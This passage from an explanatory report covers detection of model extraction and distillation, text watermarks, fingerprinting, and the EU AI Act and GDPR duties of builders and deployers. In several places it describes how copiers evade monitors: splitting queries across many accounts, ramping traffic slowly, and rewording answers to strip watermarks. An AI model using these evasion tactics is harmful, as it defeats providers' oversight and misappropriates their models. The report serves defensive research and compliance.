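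An attacker who knows the method can add dummy queries to restore the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimate that this takes at least three to ten times as many queries as the attack itself. Some attackers don't need dummy queries because they send unaltered pictures from another collection. *D-ADD* (2025) shows that PRADA is insensitive to this kind of copying.

Spreading the queries over several accounts is easier still. One of the road-sign attacks used 6,680 queries. If the attacker divided them evenly among 67 accounts, each account would make at most 100 queries, so PRADA would never calculate W for any of them.

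PRADA also works badly on text. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) tested it on queries for language models, where it did no better than chance, flagging 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers.

### Checking many accounts together

Liu and colleagues instead test a whole window of traffic, which can come from one account or many. They turn each query into an embedding and compare the window with a reference sample of past honest queries, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

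MMD² = average similarity within the window + average similarity within the reference − 2 × average similarity between the two.

The result is close to zero if both sets of queries cover the same topics in the same proportions. The operator can compare batches of honest queries with each other to see how large the result gets by chance, so they don't need examples of attacks.

With windows of 1,500 queries, the test flagged only 0.3% of windows with no queries from copiers. It flagged every window in which copiers sent at least a quarter of the queries, 93.7% when they sent a tenth, and 59% when they sent a twentieth. The test was much less useful with smaller windows. With 100 queries per window, it caught fewer than 5% of the windows in which copiers sent a tenth of the queries.

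The low false-alarm rate probably wouldn't hold in practice, because Liu and colleagues took the reference sample and the honest test queries from the same datasets, whereas real traffic changes from week to week. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) ran the MMD test on real chatbot conversations. The test was set to a 1% false-alarm rate but gave false alarms 11.6% of the time.

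Khilar also developed a monitor that looks for groups of cooperating accounts. It summarises the topics each account asked about in a week, removes the changes that all accounts share, and searches for accounts whose topics shift in the same direction. To test it, Khilar planted 50 cooperating accounts among real users. Monitors that check accounts separately caught this kind of campaign in at most 1% of weeks. In all 17 weeks of the final test, the group monitor caught campaigns that sent mathematics problems from a public dataset, with false alarms about 2% of the time. When the copiers mixed in an equal number of ordinary questions, it still caught them in roughly half the weeks.

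These results come from small groups, in which the copiers made up at least 14% of the accounts. When their share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that had both a low false-alarm rate and a useful chance of catching them. A copier can also increase its traffic slowly, so that the monitor learns to treat the copying as normal. This tactic reduced detection from 98% to 32%.

The monitor detects accounts that ask about the same things, whatever the reason. It reacted just as strongly to an honest customer who used ten accounts to test the model on a standard set of mathematics problems. It may also fail to detect relays like Moonshot's, which averaged about six requests per account per day, because the requests came from real users.

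### When most alarms are false

Like harmful model files, accounts that copy a model are rare, so false alarms can outnumber correct ones here too. Suppose 1,000 of a million accounts are copying the model. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 900 copiers and 999 other accounts.

| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the model | 1,000 | 900 |
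| Honest | 999,000 | 999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,899 |

Only 47% of the flagged accounts are guilty. If 10,000 accounts were copying, the same detector would flag 9,000 guilty accounts and 990 honest ones, so about 90% of its alarms would be correct. A provider therefore needs to estimate how common copying is to judge an alarm.

Repeating the check flags more honest accounts. If the detector ran every week and its mistakes were independent, it would flag about 50,000 honest accounts at least once in a year. Anthropic reports its classifier's false-alarm rate per request, so the rate doesn't show how many honest accounts the classifier affects.

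Requiring a second, independent kind of evidence helps a great deal. If the second check had the same error rates as the first, about 810 guilty accounts and one honest account would fail both. In practice the errors won't be fully independent, because both checks may flag an honest company that runs unusual tests from ten accounts.

Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, proposes using timing as such evidence. Suppose eight copies of a program share 40 accounts, and each waits for an answer before sending its next request from another account. Individual accounts start and stop, but the total number of requests in progress stays close to eight. If Xᵢ is the number of requests in progress on account i, the following ratio measures this:

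R = variance of (X₁ + … + X₄₀) / (variance of X₁ + … + variance of X₄₀).

R is about 1 for unrelated accounts, because their ups and downs are independent. It is lower for accounts that take turns. If two accounts alternate perfectly, their total never changes and R is 0.

Timing works best when another alarm has already identified part of a campaign. In several tests, Khilar started with a fifth of a group's accounts, and within 20 minutes the method ranked a randomly chosen remaining member above an unrelated account at least 92% of the time. Copiers can escape detection by tying each program to one account, but this can cut their output to between 55% and 61% if the provider also limits each account's usage. Timing can't establish guilt, because an honest company that spreads its work over ten keys produces the same pattern.

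### Watermarks in copied answers

If a builder fails to stop a rival from copying its model, it may still be able to show that the rival's model learned from its own. To do this, it has to put a watermark in its model's answers. The watermarks that protect model files are little use here because, as *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026) explains, a student model doesn't copy the teacher model's weights, and ordinary training examples don't teach it to respond to a secret trigger.

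Anthropic announced such a mark for future Claude models in August (*How Claude’s text watermark works*, 2026). When several words would do equally well, a model normally picks one at random. With the watermark, a secret key and the preceding words determine the pick. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can check whether a long text contains more of the words the key would have picked than chance would explain. The mark is weak in short texts, and also in code because there is often only one correct way to continue. This seriously limits its use for catching distillers, who often want programming answers.

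A student model trained on marked answers learns a slight preference for the words that the marking favours. Suppose, in a simplified scheme, that the key favours half of the suitable words at each choice. An unrelated model would pick a favoured word about 5,000 times in 10,000 choices, with a standard deviation of 50. A student that picks one 5,200 times is four standard deviations above that, which would happen by chance about once in 30,000 tests. With only 100 choices, the same 52% would be just 0.4 standard deviations above the expected half, too little to distinguish from chance.

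Published watermark tests often give very strong results. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) cites p-values below 10⁻³⁰, even with test prompts that were not in the training data. But the most sensitive tests are hard to use in a real dispute. *TextSeal* (2026) describes one that feeds the student model (the one trained on another model's output) its own training texts and checks which word it predicts at each position. *Watermark Basins* (2026) points out that an investigator who can only send queries can't run this test. Such an investigator has to count the words favoured by the watermark in the suspect model's output.

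A tiny p-value also doesn't prove that anyone broke the rules. Once Claude's answers carry the mark, copies that people post online will carry it too, and a company could collect those along with other web pages. Anthropic's mark doesn't identify users, so it can't show which account supplied the text. This protects customers' privacy, but the builder has to establish in some other way how the answers reached its rival.

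*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) sets out what a good mark should achieve. For some small number ε, the test should detect a marked student with a probability of at least 1 − ε and wrongly flag an unmarked one with a probability of at most ε. The mark should also reduce the accuracy of the teacher and the student by no more than ε. If ε is 1%, a builder who tests 200 unmarked models should expect to wrongly flag up to two of them on average.

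Marks can survive some kinds of distillation, but researchers haven't shown that they survive a determined effort to remove them. *MarkTune* (2025) found that much of a mark passed to a student of the same size and design as its teacher. That student learned from the teacher's full probabilities, which commercial APIs don't reveal. Smaller students remain untested. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) describes a mark for detecting distillation when the teacher is used only to grade the student's work. The mark consists of certain habits the student picks up in how it solves problems and presents answers. It remained detectable after further training, but deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it.

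A distiller could also have another model reword the answers before training, since Anthropic says a complete rewrite removes its watermark. Without the key, the distiller can't easily check whether the watermark is gone. Anthropic plans to offer an API that detects it, which would help teachers and publishers but could also let distillers check.

### Fingerprints and dataset inference

A fingerprint is a characteristic a model already has, so the builder doesn't need to add anything before release. One example is the ellipse that Finlayson and colleagues measured, which can help identify a stolen file or a model running under another name. But the ellipse comes from the model's last layer, so a student model has a different one.

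A model trained on another model's outputs may write like it, but models with similar training data may also write alike. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared text from 13 models and found that models in the same family usually wrote more alike than models of the same size. Similar writing is a reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence of copying.

Dataset inference checks whether a suspect model is unusually confident about the builder's private training records. Membership inference looks for the same signal in each record separately, while dataset inference pools the evidence from many records. Suppose the model is on average 0.02 more confident about 1,000 of the builder's training records than about 1,000 similar records the builder kept aside. If confidence has a standard deviation of 0.1, this difference is too small to detect from a single record,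 but across all of them it is about 4.5 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The result is convincing only if the two sets of records are alike and the rival couldn't have obtained the training records elsewhere. A hospital's private records might meet these conditions, but public web pages wouldn't, because most builders of language models use them. Distillation also weakens the evidence, because the student has never seen the records and can learn only what the teacher's answers convey about them. That may be very little if the copier asked about other things.

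### Which model is the customer getting?

Companies that host a language model often quantise it to save money. A customer may not notice, because the answers still look reasonable. Gao and colleagues developed a test that compares an API's answers with those of a trusted reference, such as weights the customer has downloaded from the builder.

The customer sends the same 25 or so prompts to both the reference and the API, about ten times each. The test then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where they have the same character or token. Suppose two answers from the reference match at 10 positions on average, two from the API match at 16, and one from each match at 11. The MMD formula combines these averages to give 10 + 16 − 2 × 11 = 4. To check whether chance could explain this result, the test shuffles all the answers into two new groups many times and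 counts how often the result is at least 4.

In trials with quantised and watermarked models, the test detected a typical change 77.4% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was much worse at detecting a reduction in precision from 32 to 16 bits per weight, which many providers consider harmless. It nearly always detected that one model had replaced another, except when both belonged to Meta's Llama family.

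In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (each a particular model at a particular provider) from nine providers, covering four Llama models. They used a stricter false-alarm rate of 1% and accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as genuine. Eleven endpoints failed. Perplexity failed on all four models, Amazon on three, Groq on two, and Fireworks and Replicate on one each. Azure, Deepinfra, Together.ai and Anyscale had no failures. Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang is a co-founder of Together.ai and say they didn't share the results with any provider before publication.

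Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's original in its outputs about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did. But failing the test doesn't show that a model's answers are worse. The size of the difference was only moderately related to accuracy on programming problems, and a watermark or a settings error could also cause a failure.

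Each test cost less than a dollar, so a hospital could afford to repeat it every month. It could also save a model's answers on the day it approved the model and use them as the reference, which would reveal later changes even if the weights were secret. Gao and colleagues' test usually detected fine-tuning after a single pass over 1,000 examples. Detecting fine-tuning would give the hospital a good reason to ask whether anyone had repeated the safety tests. For a model like Epic's, which gives scores instead of text, the hospital could rerun the model on a fixed set of invented patients and check whether any scores changed.

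Customers of unofficial resellers have more reason to be suspicious. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to three such services. At one, the answers sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from those of the official models on two sets of exam-style questions. According to the paper, a pass doesn't prove a service is honest, because the test covers only the answers it sampled. A dishonest host could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model, so customers should include prompts from their own work.

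### Who holds the logs

Each check needs different records, and a hospital, a cloud host and a builder may each hold only some of them.

| Check | Records it needs | Who usually has them |
|---|---|---|
| PRADA | Each client's inputs and the labels returned | Whoever runs the API |
| Group monitoring | Several weeks of queries, sorted by account | The builder or host, each for its own traffic |
| Timing | The account and the start and end time of each request | The builder or host |
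| Text watermark | The secret key and text from the suspect model | The builder has the key |
| Dataset inference | Training records and similar records kept aside | The builder |
| Model Equality Testing | Answers from the API and from a trusted reference | The customer |

The February campaigns Anthropic described used both its own API and other companies' clouds. If copiers who send a tenth of the queries on one platform move half of them to another platform of the same size, they account for about a twentieth of the traffic on each. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, that drop in the copiers' share reduced detection from 94% to 59%. The platforms could restore the higher rate by combining their logs, but then each customer's queries would reach another company.

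The same problem arises between a builder and its customer. If a thief copies a hospital's chat assistant through 67 patient logins, the hospital sees 67 users who each send few queries, while the builder sees a single account that mixes the thief's queries with everyone else's. The hospital could give each patient a random code, attach it to their requests, and keep the list linking codes to names private. The builder could then tell users apart without being given their names, although their messages might still identify them.

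Even a company that has all the records may not have them in a usable form. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues recommended that developers run the attacks they fear most against their own systems, make sure the logs show them, and feed those logs into the tools security analysts already use. A hospital could try this by using a few test accounts to copy its own model and seeing whether anyone notices.

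Storing queries for longer makes copying easier to detect but exposes more of what users wrote. Khilar's group monitor compares each week with the previous four and sets its alarm threshold from at least eight weeks of history. A hospital with a zero-retention agreement contributes no history, so the builder can't check its account this way. Storing embeddings instead of text would protect users' privacy less than it seems, since embeddings aren't anonymous. PRADA needs to store only 1 to 30 megabytes per client, but for a medical model that could include thousands of patients' records or scans.

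Timing records reveal much less than the text of requests and would be enough for a first check. The builder could keep them for every customer and store the text only for accounts that another alarm had already flagged. But someone still has to decide which alarms are false, which usually requires reading the requests. In the example of a million accounts, investigators would read the conversations of 999 honest customers to find 900 copiers.

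## What European law makes builders tell deployers

A hospital can require a privacy test report in its contract if it knows to ask and is a big enough customer to insist. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, makes some of this disclosure compulsory. It requires sellers of certain AI systems to tell buyers how well the systems resist attack, but the EU has postponed that duty until at least December 2027. European data protection law already applies, and it gives builders another reason to test because they need evidence before they can treat a model trained on personal data as anonymous.

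### Providers, deployers and suppliers

A company's duties under the Act depend on its role. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act with this year's changes marked, includes the definitions of provider and deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional.

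The provider is usually the builder. But if a software company buys a trained model from a laboratory and sells it under its own brand, the company is the provider and the laboratory is only a supplier. A hospital that trains a model for its own wards is both provider and deployer.

Most of the duties discussed here cover only high-risk systems, and a system can be high-risk for two reasons. The first is that it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already regulates and an outside body must assess, as is true of much diagnostic software. The second is that its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes hiring, credit scoring and sorting emergency patients by urgency.

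### Instructions for use

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to come with instructions that deployers can understand. The instructions must state the system's purpose and the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that the deployer can expect. They must also describe any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change those levels. Epic's warning about unstable scores in a patient's first hour is the kind of information Article 13 covers.

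Article 15 lists attacks the system has to withstand, including poisoned training data, misleading inputs and "confidentiality attacks". The Act doesn't define that last term, but it would naturally cover inversion and membership inference. Providers must take measures against the listed attacks "where appropriate", so a provider could decide that membership inference is not a realistic threat and never test for it. The instructions would then state a level of cybersecurity that doesn't account for leaks.

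Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe known or foreseeable circumstances in which normal use or predictable misuse could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, which may close part of this gap. The protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, so a provider that knows its model reveals patients' records would find it hard to justify leaving that risk out, though one that hasn't checked could more easily claim ignorance.

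There is no agreed unit for measuring resistance to attack, though there are familiar measures of accuracy. Technical standards were meant to help, and a provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and are still working on the others.

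Under Article 26, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell the provider about serious incidents. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a leak of records could count as one. If the provider finds that the system no longer meets the Act's requirements, it must correct the problem and inform deployers. A report from one hospital could therefore lead the provider to warn the others.

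### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one. A modification is substantial if the provider's original assessment didn't foresee it and it affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. If Epic sold its sepsis model in Europe as a high-risk system and had planned for each hospital to train it locally, a hospital that did so might remain a deployer. A hospital that retrained a finished model on its own initiative could become a provider and have to meet Article 15 itself.

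The new provider needs information that only the original one has. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote this part of Article 25 in July 2026. Where relevant to compliance, the original provider must now hand over technical documentation, disclose "known limitations and failure modes", and give access for testing. This requirement is the closest the Act comes to the exchange that was missing in the earlier cases. But it benefits only companies that become providers, not ordinary deployers, and the original provider can avoid it by clearly specifying that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

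A company that sells a high-risk system and the laboratory that trained its model must also agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs to comply. This rule exempts people who publish tools or components, other than general-purpose models, under a free and open-source licence. A company that builds a product on a free X-ray classifier therefore can't use the rule to demand test results from the classifier's builder, but it still has to meet Article 15.

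The Digital Omnibus added fines for breaking these two rules. The maximum is the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or the lower of the two for small and medium-sized firms. A small company with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000.

### General-purpose models

Article 53 covers general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chat assistants. Their builders must give documentation to companies that intend to build the models into their own systems. The documentation must explain what the model can and can't do, and state its acceptable-use policy, its size and architecture, the formats it accepts, and the type and origin of its training data. The Act's minimum contents don't include the results of attack tests or how much fine-tuning weakens refusals.

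The information may also never reach the deployer. Suppose a vendor builds a hospital's chat assistant on OpenAI's model. OpenAI must give the documentation to the vendor. If the assistant only answers questions about visiting hours, it is unlikely to be high-risk, so Article 13 probably doesn't require the vendor to pass anything on to the hospital.

Builders that release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, don't have to supply this documentation unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The argument for the exemption is that anyone can download the model and test it. Such testing helps with refusals but is less useful for membership inference, which a tester can measure properly only by knowing which records the builder used. Builders of open models must still publish a summary of their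 training content, but it doesn't identify individual records.

### What applies in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk systems because the standards and national authorities weren't ready. *AI Act*, the European Commission's official overview, gives the new dates, as does the parliamentary timeline.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Documentation for general-purpose models (Article 53) | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
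| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, and marking AI-made content (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on systems that make intimate images without consent, or child abuse material (Article 5) | 2 December 2026 |
| Articles 13, 15, 25 and 26, for uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13, 15, 25 and 26, for regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

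General-purpose models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The marking rule gave existing systems until 2 December 2026.

The new ban in Article 5 divides responsibility for misuse between provider and deployer. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system designed to make such images. It also breaks the ban by selling a system that users can foreseeably use to make them without significant technical changes, unless it has taken reasonable measures to prevent this. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for that purpose. If a group like Storm-2139 used a customer's stolen key to make sexual images of celebrities today, the ban would cover the group's use, and regulators could ask whether the provider's safeguards were adequate. The customer would not have broken the ban.

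A provider that sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A private hospital could buy a system in 2030 and have no right to Article 13 instructions, because another hospital bought the same one in 2027. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

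The Commission may also limit some duties for regulated products, including duties in Articles 13, 15 and 25, where another EU law gives equal or better protection. It has until August 2027 to specify these limits. For medical devices, the limits will depend largely on whether the Commission treats general rules on software security as equivalent to protection against attacks on models.

### When a model contains personal data

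The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It covers information about people who can be identified, but not anonymous information. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, addressed trained models in December 2024. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that regulators must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model built to reproduce facts about the people in its training data can't be anonymous. Other models may still have "absorbed" personal data in their weights.

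A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting data about patients in the training set directly from it is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining that data through queries, on purpose or by accident. Regulators consider all the means that the builder or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account their cost and the other information an attacker may have. A model used only internally may need less testing than one anybody can download, but its builder must also consider what would happen if it leaked.

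The likelihood has to be insignificant for *every* person in the data. A builder therefore can't support a claim of anonymity with an attack's average accuracy, which can be low even when the attack causes severe leaks for a few people.

If the model isn't anonymous, a hospital that runs it may itself be processing the training patients' data, and must make an appropriate check that the builder obtained the data lawfully. The EDPB suggests asking where the data came from, whether it came from a data breach, and whether a regulator or court has found that the builder broke the law. The check should be more thorough when the risks are greater. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to declare that their systems comply with data protection law, but regulators don't have to accept that declaration as proof.

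The hospital could lose its model if it checks carelessly, because a regulator can order a builder to delete a model trained on unlawfully obtained data. Mondaq's *Data protection and training AI models*, a legal commentary, warns that deployers may be unable to meet their own obligations if an outside supplier developed the model unlawfully. If the model is truly anonymous, the builder's earlier violation doesn't affect the hospital's use of it.

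### Test results as evidence

A builder that claims its model is anonymous has to support the claim, so the tests in the earlier sections matter legally. The EDPB lists membership and attribute inference, model inversion, and the repetition of training data among the attacks to test. It also mentions the ratio of training data to model parameters, which resembles one of Preen and Smith's quick checks. It wants the builder's documentation to show regulators who ran each test, when, how and with what results, and ideally to include whatever the builder told deployers about the remaining risks.

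If a regulator can't confirm from this file that the builder took effective measures, it can find that the builder has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. A missing test counts against the builder, whereas under Article 13 a builder might benefit from not testing. The EDPB accepts a passed test only as evidence of resistance to the attacks tested, so a report from 2024 may be weak evidence that a model resists an attack published in 2026.

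Patients could use attacks as evidence too. A patient who got a model to print a passage from their own psychiatric letter would have a strong case, because nobody could have guessed the wording. Membership inference would be harder to use in court. The patient would have to show how confident the model would have been without their record, and only someone with the training data can build the comparison model needed to show that. Zhang, Das and colleagues argue in a 2024 paper, cited by the EDPB, that such attacks can't prove that a model was trained on a particular person's data.

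### A hospital buys a diagnostic model

Suppose a European hospital buys software this month that looks for lung cancer in X-rays. A company trained the model on scans and records from three other hospitals, and an outside body has assessed the software as a medical device. The AI Act doesn't yet entitle the hospital to the instructions described in Article 13. Medical-device law requires instructions for use, including minimum IT security measures, but those measures mainly concern networks and access.

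Once Article 13 applies, the hospital should receive much more, though some of the most useful information will still go to others.

| Information | Who is entitled to it under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Purpose, accuracy, known risks and expected level of cybersecurity | The hospital |
| Detailed test reports and the design of the defences | Regulators and the body that assesses the product |
| Known failure modes and access for testing | A company that becomes a new provider |
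| The training patients' records | The body that assesses the product, where it needs them for its assessment, and regulators in some cases |

The hospital may therefore never learn which attacks the company tried, how many patients those attacks identified, or whether a different attack would have worked better. A regulator could have a signed report containing the answers. The hospital can ask for the report in the contract, but the company can cite trade secrets and refuse.

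If an attacker then uses the hospital's system to extract the records of patients in the training data, the AI Act provides for fines but no compensation. Under the GDPR, patients can claim compensation from any organisation responsible for unlawful processing that harmed them. The company would be the obvious target, because it chose the data and trained the model. The hospital could also be liable if it failed to check the model's origins or left the system open to strangers. When two organisations are responsible for the same processing and the harm it caused, a patient can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can recover a share from the other. An organisation escapes liability if it proves that it was in no way responsible, so the hospital should keep a record of what it asked and what the company answered.

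If the hospital instead fine-tunes the model on its own patients' scans and those leak, the hospital would normally bear the main responsibility because it decided to use the data, even if the company supplied the training software. It would also have to report the breach to the regulator within 72 hours of discovering it, unless a risk to the patients was unlikely, and tell the patients if the risk was high. A warning from the company about settings that encourage memorisation would have helped the hospital avoid the leak. The EDPB's opinion gives little guidance on this case because it expressly leaves aside the GDPR's special rules for health data.

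### Voluntary guidance from Britain, ETSI and NIST

Some voluntary guidance addresses the handoff more directly than the AI Act does. The British government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, recommends that developers share the findings of their security tests with "system operators", roughly this report's deployers, and tell them about any threats the developers can't resolve. It also recommends that developers check that users can't reconstruct a model's training data from its outputs. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into baseline security requirements later that year.

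These points bind a supplier only if they are written into a contract, which a hospital could do. Following the ETSI requirements doesn't create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act, because they aren't among its harmonised standards. British data protection law is binding, but the EDPB's opinion isn't binding in Britain, where the regulator, the ICO, has published its own conclusions on generative AI. Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* compares those conclusions with the EDPB's opinion.

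NIST's guidance is voluntary too. Its classification of attacks doesn't require builders to disclose anything, but it gives builders and deployers common names for the attacks they test for. The EDPB cites the January 2024 edition in its discussion of how attackers extract data, so European regulators may use an American classification to judge whether a builder's tests were thorough.

### Helping attackers and burdening small firms

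One objection to these duties is that attackers can read the instructions too. This is a real risk for many of the uses listed in Annex III, because providers will have to upload the instructions to a public EU database. Those uses could include a hospital's emergency triage tool. If the provider disclosed in the instructions that the model leaked records of patients with rare diseases, an attacker who read them would know whom to target.

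But keeping the weakness from hospitals wouldn't remove it. OpenAI's customers could measure the width of its models whether or not the company published it, and attackers can use membership inference without the builder disclosing the weakness. A deployer that knows about a leak can limit queries, hide confidence scores or decline to buy the model. The provider could state the general risk and the necessary precautions in the public instructions, then give customers the attack results under a confidentiality agreement. This wouldn't work for a model that anyone can download, because the provider wouldn't know who the deployers are.

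Cost is a more serious objection. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the July changes were mostly cosmetic and only provided more time. Hintze Law's *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment* warns that documenting a model's anonymity may be extremely difficult or too expensive because the methods are still being researched. A company with ten employees may have nobody who can run LiRA or train 100 shadow models.

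The EU has reduced some of this burden. Smaller firms can use a simplified form for their technical documentation and scale their quality-management systems to their size. *Transparency and Provision of Information*, appliedAI Institute's guide to Article 13 for engineers, also recommends that builders collect much of the information automatically during development. A builder that can't prove its model is anonymous may still be able to sell it if both the builder and its customers treat the model as personal data and have a lawful reason to use it.

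These measures make the paperwork cheaper but don't cover the cost of attack tests. Exempting small firms from testing would be risky, because a company with records from only a few hundred patients is more likely to produce an overfitted model that leaks them. The GRAIMATTER team suggested that research environments share experts, and small companies could similarly pay for a shared testing service.
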